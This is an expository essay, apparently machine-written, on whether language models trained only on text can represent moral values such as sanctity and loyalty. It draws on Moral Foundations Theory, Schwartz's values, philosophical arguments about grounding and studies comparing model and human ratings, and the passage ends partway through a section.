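# Whether language models trained without lived experience represent sanctity, loyalty and other human moral values

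## The values in question and the senses in which a model can represent them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. Many people now ask these chatbots moral questions. The answers can depend on values such as sanctity, loyalty to a group and respect for tradition, which people learn largely through lived experience, such as feeling disgust, being taught by their families when to kneel or keep quiet, and taking pride in a country or a team. A language model has only what people have written about these things. Whether it can still represent the values depends a good deal on what "represent" means.

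*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* includes a survey item in which a morgue employee eats his pepperoni pizza off a dead body. A person and a chatbot may both call this degrading, but they may not mean the same thing. The person probably winced before finding the word, while the chatbot has no body to react with. Yet the chatbot may also compare the act with spitting on a grave and explain why it would trouble a mourner more than a pathologist, which would be odd if the word had no meaning for it. Two theories from psychology identify the values at issue more precisely.

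### Moral Foundations Theory

For decades many moral psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that all virtue was ultimately justice. In his scheme, valuing group loyalty or respecting authority was an intermediate stage in a child's moral development. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) traces its view to Kohlberg's critics. Carol Gilligan argued that care is a second basis of morality, which cannot be derived from justice. Richard Shweder, an anthropologist working in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, described three moral languages: one of harm and rights, one of duty and loyalty, and one of sanctity and sin. In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph searched such theories, along with work on other primates, for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and have an evolutionary explanation. They compared these concerns to the five kinds of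 taste receptor that all people share, even though their cuisines differ enormously.

Moral foundations theory proposes five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which some questionnaires call "purity"). According to the theory, each arose in response to an old problem of survival. Sanctity, for instance, began with the avoidance of disease. It was first triggered by waste and sick people, and its emotion is disgust. Cultures later built virtues such as chastity and piety on it. Rival researchers trace all moral judgement, including judgements about sanctity, to perceived harm.

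Graham and colleagues call the foundations innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience" but still open to revision by it. They illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. The monkeys learned to fear snakes after one video of an adult monkey frightened by a plastic snake, but did not learn to fear flowers from a video of an adult frightened by plastic ones. Graham and colleagues suggest that children are likewise ready to learn some moral lessons and not others, and that which lessons they get depends on the culture around them.

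Psychologists group care and fairness as the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as the binding foundations, which hold groups together. In American surveys, liberals give much more weight to the individualizing foundations than to the binding ones, while conservatives weight all five more equally.

Haidt proposed liberty, the resentment of domination, as a sixth foundation in 2012. In 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most of psychology's subjects. Their early data from the United States and India show that the older questionnaire's fairness scale measured equality but missed proportionality. Among the Americans,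 scores on that scale correlated at 0.47 with distress at income inequality, but at 0.00 with the belief that hard-working people should end up with more money.

The new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, asks people about general statements. Candidates for its sanctity scale included statements that chastity is an important virtue and that drinking alcohol pollutes the soul. Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes instead describes in a sentence something that "you see" a person do, and the respondent rates how wrong it is from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Someone can value loyalty in general and still judge a disloyal colleague leniently, so the two instruments can give different results. The examples below come from Kirgis (2025), *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. The emotions come from Graham and colleagues, except the one for liberty.

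| Foundation | Family | Typical emotions | A vignette that breaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | individualizing | compassion, anger at the culprit | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | individualizing | anger, gratitude, guilt | A student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam |
| Loyalty | binding | group pride, rage at traitors | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
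| Authority | binding | respect, fear | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders |
| Sanctity | binding | disgust | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before he cooks it |
| Liberty | added later | resentment | A man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party |

The sanctity vignettes all involve physical disgust. Their designers left out desecrated flags and crosses because a symbol can also become sacred for reasons of loyalty or authority. Scores on these items therefore show how a person or model judges contamination and deviant sex, but they show little about holiness.

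### Schwartz's basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied what people want from life and which of their aims conflict, a broader question than what they find wrong. *Basic Human Values* defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, matters more or less to a given person and guides what that person does. Schwartz derives ten values from three needs that every society has to meet: people's needs as biological organisms, the need for people to coordinate with each other, and the need for groups to survive.

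The ten values form a circle, in the order self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. Stimulation is opposite tradition, for example, because someone who chases novelty will find it hard to keep up inherited customs. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement from samples in 67 nations.

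Four of the ten matter most here:

- Tradition is respect for and acceptance of the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion.
- Conformity is restraint of impulses that might upset others or break social rules. Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the circle because both put the self below outside expectations. With conformity the expectations come from people one deals with, such as parents, teachers and bosses, and can change; with tradition they come from the past and are fixed.
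- Security is the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself.
- Benevolence is care for the people one is in frequent contact with, the in-group. Care for everybody, and for nature, belongs to universalism.

The circle also implies that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested this using survey answers from more than 35,000 Europeans on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. People who put more weight on tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while those who put more weight on universalism and hedonism tended to agree. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, which researchers can combine into the original ten.

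Psychologists often measure these values with portraits, which are short descriptions of a person that respondents compare with themselves. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots a questionnaire with 40 portraits. One, for tradition, describes a man who cares about religious belief and tries hard to do what his religion requires, and the respondent marks how much this man "is or is not like you". This is a strange question for a chatbot, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, replied to one portrait that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Whether such answers measure a model's values at all is a separate problem.

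The two theories overlap but divide values differently. Schwartz has no value called sanctity. On a map of single value words that the Common Cause Foundation (2023) redrew from his work, "devout" falls under tradition and "clean" under security, so a concern that Haidt treats as one is split between two values. Loyalty is also split. A portrait published by the German social-science institute GESIS counts loyalty to one's friends as benevolence, while a sense of belonging and the safety of the nation fall under security. The theories also use "authority" differently. In Schwartz's survey it means the right to command and belongs to power, whereas in Moral Foundations Theory it means deference to those who command, which is closer to Schwartz's conformity and tradition.

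More fundamentally, the two sets of scores measure different things. A Schwartz profile shows how someone prioritises ten competing values, several of which, such as hedonism, have little to do with right and wrong. The foundations concern only moral judgement, and a person can score high on all of them. A model might therefore condemn every breach of sanctity in the vignettes and still place tradition near the bottom of its priorities without contradiction.

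### How a language model comes about, and what it lacks

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is called a base model. Nobody has given it a rule about holy places, but it will be better at continuing "she took off her shoes before she entered the" if its numbers somehow capture which buildings call for bare feet.

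A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on scores that human raters or other models give to its replies. This gives the resulting assistant a certain manner and certain priorities. A model's leanings on loyalty or sanctity could come from either stage, and researchers cannot tell which by giving the finished model a questionnaire. Kirgis found that models from the same company make similar moral judgements, which fits an origin in post-training, though he notes that his method cannot establish this.

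"Without human experience" is therefore true in that a model has not lived a human life, but misleading because its training text is full of other people's experience. That text includes converts' diaries, sermons, soldiers' letters, and forum posts by people whose families have cast them out. The people who wrote these texts had the innate "first draft" that Graham and colleagues describe, and the upbringing that revised it, and both left traces in their writing. Many current models also take in pictures, and Segerer notes that Gemini handles video too.

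A language model has not lived through the experiences that, in Schwartz's account, shape people's priorities. Parents with dependent children avoid risks and so give less priority to stimulation. As strength and the senses decline, he expects security and tradition to become more important and hedonism less so. People who have gone through economic hardship and upheaval put more weight on security than those who grew up safe. A model has access to descriptions of these experiences, but it has never grown old or had a child to feed. Post-training resembles an upbringing in one respect, since approval and disapproval shape later behaviour. However, the raters are not the model's kin, and it has no social standing among them that it could lose.

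### Six senses of "represent"

People who argue about whether a model "has" or "gets" a value such as sanctity often mean different abilities. At least six are worth separating, because the kind of evidence differs for each.

- *Recognising* the value in a text. Given the morgue scene, the model picks out sanctity, and not care or fairness, as what the act offends against. Researchers check this against the labels that human readers give.
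- *Encoding* it internally. Somewhere in the model's activity while it processes the scene there is a pattern that goes with sanctity across many different texts, and that affects the output when researchers change it.
- *Giving it weight* in judgement. The model rates the act as seriously wrong, or lets sanctity count against convenience when the two collide.
- *Estimating* a group's values correctly. The model predicts how Egyptians or American Baptists would answer, and surveys of those people bear it out.
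- *Acting* on it. A model that plans the food for a Muslim family's funeral leaves out pork and wine without a reminder.
- *Understanding or feeling* it. The value matters to the model from the inside, or at least the model grasps what it is for the value to matter to someone.

The last of these is the hardest to test and the one critics usually care about. Both theories give them some reason to. The first feature of values that Schwartz (2022) lists is that they are "beliefs linked inextricably to affect". Graham and colleagues describe a girl in a traditional Hindu household who has bowed to elders and gods since early childhood, and who as an adult starts to bow when she meets a respected politician. They point out that her knowledge of deference includes feelings and movements as well as facts. If understanding respect partly consists of such knowledge, a model with perfect marks on the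 other five would still fall short, but those marks would be nearly conclusive evidence that it understands respect if understanding is the ability to use a concept correctly across cases.

Even recognition, which sounds the easiest, is hard to score because people disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans label 5,211 social media posts for Schwartz's 19 values. Everyone who read the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality in it and no one saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across the posts, people agreed with one another only weakly, and an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with them even less. The researchers then trained a model further and tuned it to each reader with a few of that reader's own labels. Its predictions matched the reader's labels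 better than other people's labels did, so a good part of the first model's disagreement with readers came from giving one answer for all of them.

A model can represent a value in some of the six senses but not in others. In one loyalty vignette, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans. For the survey that included the morgue scene, the researchers changed him into the Polish ambassador in Germany, presumably because an insult to somebody else's country doesn't test loyalty to one's own. A model might read the Polish version, identify the breach as one of loyalty and correctly predict that older Poles will judge the joke more harshly than students do. Asked for its own rating, the same model might answer "not too wrong", and it might write three more such jokes when the ambassador's speechwriter asks for them. It would then recognise loyalty and estimate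 other people's loyalty well, but give loyalty little weight and not act on it. One could find out whether it encodes loyalty internally only by examining its internals. The model also belongs to no country, so no country's humiliation would be its own.

Kirgis found something close to the first part of that picture in 21 real models from six companies. When the vignettes were grouped by moral foundation, the models ranked the groups roughly as Americans had. But they judged breaches of loyalty more mildly than the Americans, by a wider margin than for any other foundation. A retired teacher in Kraków might be the opposite of the imagined model. She would be hurt by the joke at once and unwilling to repeat it, but quite wrong about how many of her compatriots would mind.

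## The argument that these values cannot be learned without experience

The ambassador's joke would hurt the retired teacher in Kraków, while a model that correctly files it under loyalty presumably feels nothing. Several older arguments in moral philosophy, and some newer ones about computers and language, imply that only the teacher grasps what loyalty is. Put together, they run roughly like this:

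1. To grasp sanctity or loyalty is to be disposed to respond in certain ways, for example with disgust at a defiled body, awe in a holy place or attachment to one's own people.
2. Those responses need a body, a practice in which one takes part, or membership in a group.
3. A model that has learned only from text has none of these.
4. So the model does not grasp sanctity or loyalty.

"Grasp" here means understanding or feeling, the last of the six senses of "represent". The argument does not rule out the other five. A model could recognise a breach of sanctity, encode it, give it weight, estimate how Egyptians would judge it and act accordingly without contradicting any of the argument's four lines. Ruling out those abilities too requires a further premise, that whoever fails to grasp a value will eventually misapply it. Only some of the thinkers below accept this premise.

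### Where the premises come from

The first premise comes from moral sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement rests on feeling. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reasoning only compares ideas and that no such comparison reveals the wrongness of an act, so people must detect wrongness by feeling. He concluded that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". For Hume, the uneasiness one feels at cruelty is itself the disapproval, rather than a response to an earlier judgement.

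Hume thought, however, that moral approval was a distinct kind of pleasure, just as the pleasure of good music differs from that of good wine. A score for better or worse, like the ones raters give a model's replies in post-training, would not be enough for him. The feeling also has to come from considering a character in general, apart from one's own interests, which is how people can respect an enemy. By that test, the Kraków teacher's hurt might be wounded pride rather than a moral judgement. Scholars still disagree about what Hume's thesis amounts to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes.

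The philosopher Jesse Prinz revived the view with evidence from psychology. According to Eggers (2022, *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*), Prinz holds that an emotional response is both necessary and sufficient for a moral judgement, and that the judgement therefore consists in the response. Some of his evidence comes from Haidt, who proposed in 2001 a theory called social intuitionism, in which moral verdicts are usually fast intuitions and reasoning follows, mostly to persuade other people. In one of Haidt's studies, people condemned a brother and sister who slept together once, in secret and with contraception. An interviewer answered their objections, and many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Later, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word such as "often".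 They then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word.

Both experiments concern disgust, so they are more relevant to sanctity than to the other values. Even for sanctity, they don't fully support the first premise, because Haidt describes how people usually arrive at a verdict, which doesn't show that nobody could understand the verdict in another way.

Another source of the premise is the study of words such as "treachery" and "blasphemy", which describe an act and condemn it at once. Bernard Williams called the concepts they express "thick". John McDowell argued in 1981 that one cannot always learn the description separately from the condemnation. Wearing shoes in a shrine, stepping over a book and laughing on a certain day of the year may have nothing in common except that some community finds them irreverent. An outsider who had no idea why the community minds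 these acts could memorise the list, but wouldn't know whether a new act belonged on it. McDowell's point, unlike Hume's, concerns the ability to apply the word, so it supplies the extra step from failing to grasp a value to misapplying it.

The classic text for the second premise is Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, which argues that ideas are copies of earlier impressions, meaning sensations and feelings. Hume's evidence is that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it. His example is that a blind man can form no notion of colours, though later research on blind people has complicated this. Hume thinks the same is true of character, to a lesser degree. A man of mild manners can form no idea of "inveterate revenge or cruelty", and a selfish heart cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship. By this reasoning, something with no attachments would be unlikely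 to form an idea of loyalty. Graham and colleagues describe a Hindu girl who learned deference by bowing, and her case shows how such an impression might come from a practice and a posture as well as from an emotion.

The argument also claims that text cannot substitute for experience. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more undefined words. Harnad thinks someone who already knows a language could learn this way with great difficulty, as scholars do when they decipher dead scripts, but someone who knows no language could not. His solution is to ground some elementary words in perception. A person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise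 a zebra on first seeing one, because the new word inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

Someone who knows what horses and stripes look like can learn "zebra" from a definition, and much of the vocabulary of sanctity might work the same way. Someone who has felt revulsion and reverence can work out "desecration" from a definition. If Harnad is right, a language model has the definition but has felt neither. In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad (2024) calls grounding in words parasitic on the direct grounding that people get through their senses and movements. He tells ChatGPT that its words have no direct link to objects and that it doesn't feel like anything for ChatGPT to understand a sentence. A robot with all the abilities of a human being would have the link, but we still could not explain how or why it felt anything, if it did.

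The best-known argument of this kind about language models is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). The paper defines meaning as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. It defines understanding as working out the intention from the expression. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but never the intentions paired with them.

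In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus may fool A while she only wants company, because small talk is mainly social and only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies with some praise that B often used. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus cannot help her.

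Bender and Koller make a stronger claim than John Searle did with the Chinese Room, the older thought experiment they build on. Searle imagined a person who follows a rulebook and gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Bender and Koller predict that a system that has learned only from form will fail a sensitive enough test. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice, which weakens the prediction but doesn't affect the definition of meaning.

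*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two objections that people often conflate. The first, which it traces to Harnad, is that the model's words don't connect to the things they name. The second is that the model has no intention to communicate. Sanctity seems more exposed to the first objection, because so much of it concerns flesh, blood and food. Loyalty is more exposed to the second, because a pledge is empty if whoever makes it intends nothing by it, even if every word in it refers to something.

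### Whether grasping a value means feeling it

Rationalists such as Kant hold that moral judgement comes from reason and that feelings at most accompany or prompt it. Jones (2006) uses the hypnosis experiment to defend this view against Prinz. If a participant who understands the concept of wrongness learns that the hypnotist's suggestion fully explains why she found an act wrong, she will withdraw her verdict. Someone who kept the verdict would only be reporting disgust. A moral judgement has to respond to reasons, so disgust alone is not sufficient for one. Critics of sentimentalism cite psychopathy to argue that feelings are not necessary either. In one experiment, people with psychopathy, who feel little guilt or pity, distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention about as well as a comparison group.

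Jones herself offers sentimentalists a possible reply, neosentimentalism, which holds that to judge an act degrading is to judge that disgust would be a fitting response to it, whether or not one feels any at the moment. This view allows for reasons while keeping the feeling as part of the concept. Somebody who had never felt disgust could judge that it was fitting, but would know it only by name. The people with psychopathy are no counterexample, since they have presumably felt disgust and anger. Rationalism also fits fairness better than it fits the morgue pizza. People who condemn the pizza soon run out of reasons, and few of them change their minds when they do. Religious law gives many reasons for its prohibitions, so the rationalist has a stronger case where sanctity means holiness rather than contamination.

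Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, but that existing models still do not qualify as moral agents. Semler imagines a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason is not a moral one, and Semler thinks the same is true of all of ChatGPT's reasons, because it learned to produce what human raters prefer. Semler admits that children also learn from scolding and praise, but they later become able to reflect on the principles behind the scolding and praise. Whether a model can do this depends on what it does now, so knowing how it was rewarded is not enough to settle the question.

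Moral testimony raises a different problem for the first premise. A visitor to Thailand learns from her host that pointing one's feet at a statue of the Buddha is disrespectful. The host is reliable, so it seems that she now knows this, although she has felt nothing. A language model has taken in testimony of this sort on an enormous scale. The philosopher Alison Hills replies that such a visitor has knowledge without understanding. Semler quotes the six abilities that Hills requires of someone who understands why a claim is true:

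- following another person's explanation of it
- explaining it in one's own words
- drawing the conclusion from the reasons
- drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case
- giving the right reasons when one starts from the conclusion
- giving the right reasons in the similar case too

A visitor who has only memorised the rule might not see that climbing onto the statue for a photograph would be worse.

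This is a good defence of the gap between being told and understanding, but it weakens the original argument, because all six abilities involve using explanations and none involves disgust or awe. A model that had all six would understand by Hills's standard even if it felt nothing. The standard is lower still in Paulina Sliwa's rival account, which Semler also discusses. In her view, anyone who knows right from wrong already understands it, whether or not they can put the reasons into words. Semler doubts that models meet either standard, and cites two experiments from 2023. In one, models gave up correct answers when a user objected with bad arguments, and in the other, they failed to multiply long numbers. Because of their age, both experiments are weak evidence about current models.

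After two years in a village, an anthropologist can say which foods a widow must avoid and predict what the elders will decide about a tinned fish that nobody there has seen before, yet she feels no horror at the thought of a widow eating it. Williams accepted that such cases are possible. He agreed with McDowell that an observer has to understand the point of a thick concept from the perspective of the people who use it, but he thought she could do this in imagination without adopting the concept herself. If Williams is right, someone can master a taboo without having the response that premise 1 requires.

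But the anthropologist has experience of her own to draw on. She has mourned, she has felt disgust, and she grew up with food rules that she would be embarrassed to break. She understands the widow's taboo by comparing it with her own. Her success shows that a person can understand a taboo without having this particular response, but it does not show whether anyone could do so without having any such responses. A language model has no lived experience to start from. If it still gives the elders' answer about the tinned fish, then either it has acquired the same skill in another way or the skill never depended on imagination.

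### What Mary lacks

The second premise is that the responses need a body, a practice or a membership. One could accept this and still deny that anything worth knowing is lost without them. The usual test case is a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something and concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind.

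A model that has read everything about disgust resembles Mary before she leaves her black-and-white room. If she lacked a fact about colour, the model lacks a fact about disgust that cannot be learned from text. To the extent that this fact is part of what sanctity is, the model's knowledge of sanctity is incomplete. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow denied that Mary lacked a fact. In their view, she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it at a glance. Earl Conee held that she becomes acquainted with something she already knew all about. If any of the three is right, Mary already knew all the facts about colour. A model could likewise know all the facts about disgust without having felt it, and could tell a host which dishes would offend the guests.

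Hume himself described an exception that supports the same conclusion. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one would notice the gap if the shades were laid out in order, and Hume thought he could supply the missing shade from his own imagination. An idea can therefore arise without its impression if one knows where it belongs among neighbouring ideas. In the *Enquiry*, Hume dismisses the case as too unusual to change the general rule. It is less unusual for a language model, whose training consists of learning how words relate to the words around them.

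A defender of the argument can reply that both of these people already have closely related experience. Mary has seen black, white and grey, and the man has seen all the other blues, but the model would have to fill in the whole spectrum from a description of how the shades are arranged. Acquaintance may also matter more in morality than in colour. Hume remarks that being angry moves a person in a way that merely thinking about anger does not. Loyalty without any pull towards one's own side looks like a mere opinion about loyalty, so a model that lacks "only" acquaintance with the pull may lack the main part of loyalty. Even so, training could give a model a steady tendency to side with somebody, and that tendency would act as a pull without being a feeling.

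The comparison with Mary is of limited use for loyalty. Mary lacks the experience of seeing colour, which she can get by leaving her room. Loyalty depends on a relationship, such as membership in a people, so a model given even a strong feeling of attachment would still need someone to be attached to.

### Whether text is part of the practice

Critics of the third premise say that it treats text as a report about moral life from the outside. *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action* (Li 2022) presents a contrary account, written with the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which people use language to start, preserve, revise and act on moral norms. Gestures are enough for some of this. In one experiment, a meaningful look with raised eyebrows from an adult before a joint game was enough to make children aged five to seven rely on him more and protest more when he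 let them down. According to Li and Tomasello, other parts of morality need language. These include giving things a status (as when a group counts an object as sacred or a day as holy), codifying religious rules, settling whom a norm protects, and gossiping about who broke it.

Children pick up norms from small differences in wording. Li had three-and-a-half-year-olds set up a tea party with a partner who recommended some items as what "we always use" at Duke University and others as what she felt like using that day. The children followed her recommendations more often when she phrased them as rules.

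If this account is right, a rabbi's ruling or a quarrel in a parish newsletter about who may be buried in the churchyard is part of the practice. A model that has learned from millions of such texts would then have had some contact with the practice, and premise 3 would be false as it stands. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and Tomasello for this reason and treats models as a way to test whether moral structure can arise from language alone. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues more generally that large bodies of text mirror the world, and that models therefore already understand language in an elementary sense.

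Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing one run, could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short checks that state which output a program should give for which input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to recognise these tests would have partial grounding. Moral text contains many passages that resemble unit tests. For example, a man describes on a forum what he did at his father's funeral, and strangers tell him whether it was disgraceful.

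They also limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, and allow that further data could supply some meaning. The argument therefore covers base models trained only on text. It does not apply without changes to chatbots, which have gone through post-training and in many cases also take in pictures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as still "deeply divided" on whether models understand, says that symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perceptions or interactions with the physical or social world. Chatbots interact with people constantly, and developers can use some of the users' reactions to change the next model.

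The reply is that a language model learns the norms a culture elaborates in language but lacks the "natural morality" that Li and Tomasello see beneath them. This consists of sympathy, mutual dependence and basic fairness, which people have whether or not anyone has taught them a norm. Norms also hold between participants who share what Li and Tomasello call common ground, meaning that each knows the other knows the norm. Tomasello (2019) ties obligation to agreements and promises between individuals, in which a breach brings protest from one side and excuses or an apology from the other. Learning about such commitments from text does not make a model a party to them.

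Research on children partly supports this argument. Bender and Koller mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German, and infants who picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from a recording. Participation evidently matters to how children learn. But language models have become fluent in German from text alone, so studies of children are a poor guide to what models need.

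The objection is therefore stronger for some parts of these values than for others. Groups use words to settle such things as whether a cloth is holy or when a fast ends, so text may convey most of this part. Revulsion at a corpse is an older kind of response, which animals have without language. The sanctity items in the Moral Foundations Vignettes all deal with physical disgust, so they test models on the part that text should convey least well.

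### A strong version and a weak one

In the strong version of the argument, a model without experience cannot represent these values in any sense of "represent". This version needs the extra premise that anyone who doesn't grasp a value will misapply it, which McDowell, and Bender and Koller, support in different ways. The weak version rules out only understanding in the felt sense and leaves the other five senses to be settled by measurement. Harnad's later position is close to the weak version, since he grants that ChatGPT has an astonishing capacity to do things with language but denies that it understands.

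One solid success in any of the five senses would refute the strong version, provided that the model could not have succeeded from memory. Researchers could invent a people with its own taboos, describe a few dozen rulings, and ask the model to judge cases that differ from all of them. They could also look for a pattern inside the model that correlates with sanctity and test whether steering along it changes the answers, as Yu and colleagues attempt to do. The strong version would gain support if models kept failing on new cases of sanctity and loyalty while handling care and fairness well, and if larger models failed just as often.

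The weak version allows for good answers, so they cannot refute it. Refuting it would take evidence against its premises, and some of the best evidence would come from people. If someone who had never been able to feel disgust understood sanctity as well as her neighbours, by their own account and in hard cases, premise 1 would be wrong about sanctity or would need another feeling in place of disgust. In models, the relevant evidence would be a state that works like disgust. Contaminated things would trigger it, it would affect unrelated judgements as disgust did under hypnosis, and argument would weaken it only slowly. A sceptic could still deny that the model feels this state, but the dispute would then be more about consciousness than about sanctity.

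Premise 3 is the easiest to test directly. Developers could train two models on the same text and give one of them images and sound as well. If that model judged contamination more as people do, the missing senses would explain part of the gap between text-only models and people. If both models matched people equally well, that would suggest either that text already conveys what the senses would add or that images and sound are a poor substitute for bodily reactions such as nausea.

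## How much text conveys of concepts rooted in the body

Researchers can test part of the claim that bodily concepts need a body. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they experience ordinary things through each sense and each part of the body, and researchers can ask a model the same questions. If text leaves out what a body supplies, the model's answers should differ from people's mostly on the questions about the body.

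### How models and people rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words, using human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities that don't directly involve a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The sixth sense was interoception, the perception of states inside one's own body, such as hunger or a racing heart.

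When the researchers asked the models the Lancaster questions, the models responded that they had no body through which to experience anything. The researchers then changed "you" to "human beings" in the question. The answers therefore show how well a model estimates human experience, but not whether it has any experience of its own.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the ratings and ignores their size. Suppose people rank five words by how strongly they feel what each word names inside the body, from strongest to weakest, as hunger, nausea, shame, incense, flag. A model ranks them as nausea, hunger, incense, shame, flag, so four of the words are one place off. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is a word's difference in rank and *n* is the number of words. Here that is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Identical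 orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

People also disagree with one another, so a perfect 1 would be an unfair target. The researchers therefore tested, for each feature, whether a model agreed less with individual people than those people did with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no shortfall.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini | All four models |
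|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 features) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 features) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

These counts may overstate how well the models do on the bodily features. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensorimotor feature but only 105 for each sensory and 196 for each motor one, and a shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs. They suggest that the motor results are low either because people seldom write about how they move or because motor concepts depend more than the others on actually moving. More text would help only in the first case.

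GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while their successors, GPT-4 and Gemini, also learned from pictures. The successors improved most on features closely related to sight in the human ratings, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a feature was related to sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of pictures, because the companies have disclosed little about how else the models differ. GPT-4 also did nearly as well as people on taste, where GPT-3.5 had done worst, and taste is almost unrelated to sight in the human ratings. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Pictures may well have helped GPT-4, but some other difference between the models evidently helped too.

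All four models date from 2022 to 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) studies 21 newer models and includes a similar test with 751 nouns and 14 scales. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 on average. The paper gives the human ceiling, the agreement between two panels of people, as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the best models either come close to it or practically match it.

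Ratings for the senses improved steeply with model size. Google's Gemma went from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) to 0.70 with 27 billion. Ratings for movement remained the weakest, though only one of the 14 scales measured it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 0.88 on the senses but 0.12 on movement. Even most of the small models did well on emotional and social ratings.

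### What models mention without being asked

Chlapanis and colleagues also tried a more open task, in which people and models list whatever comes to mind for an abstract noun. Someone who reads "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Each model listed four things for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and mere verbal association. Sorting a sample by hand gave nearly the same results.

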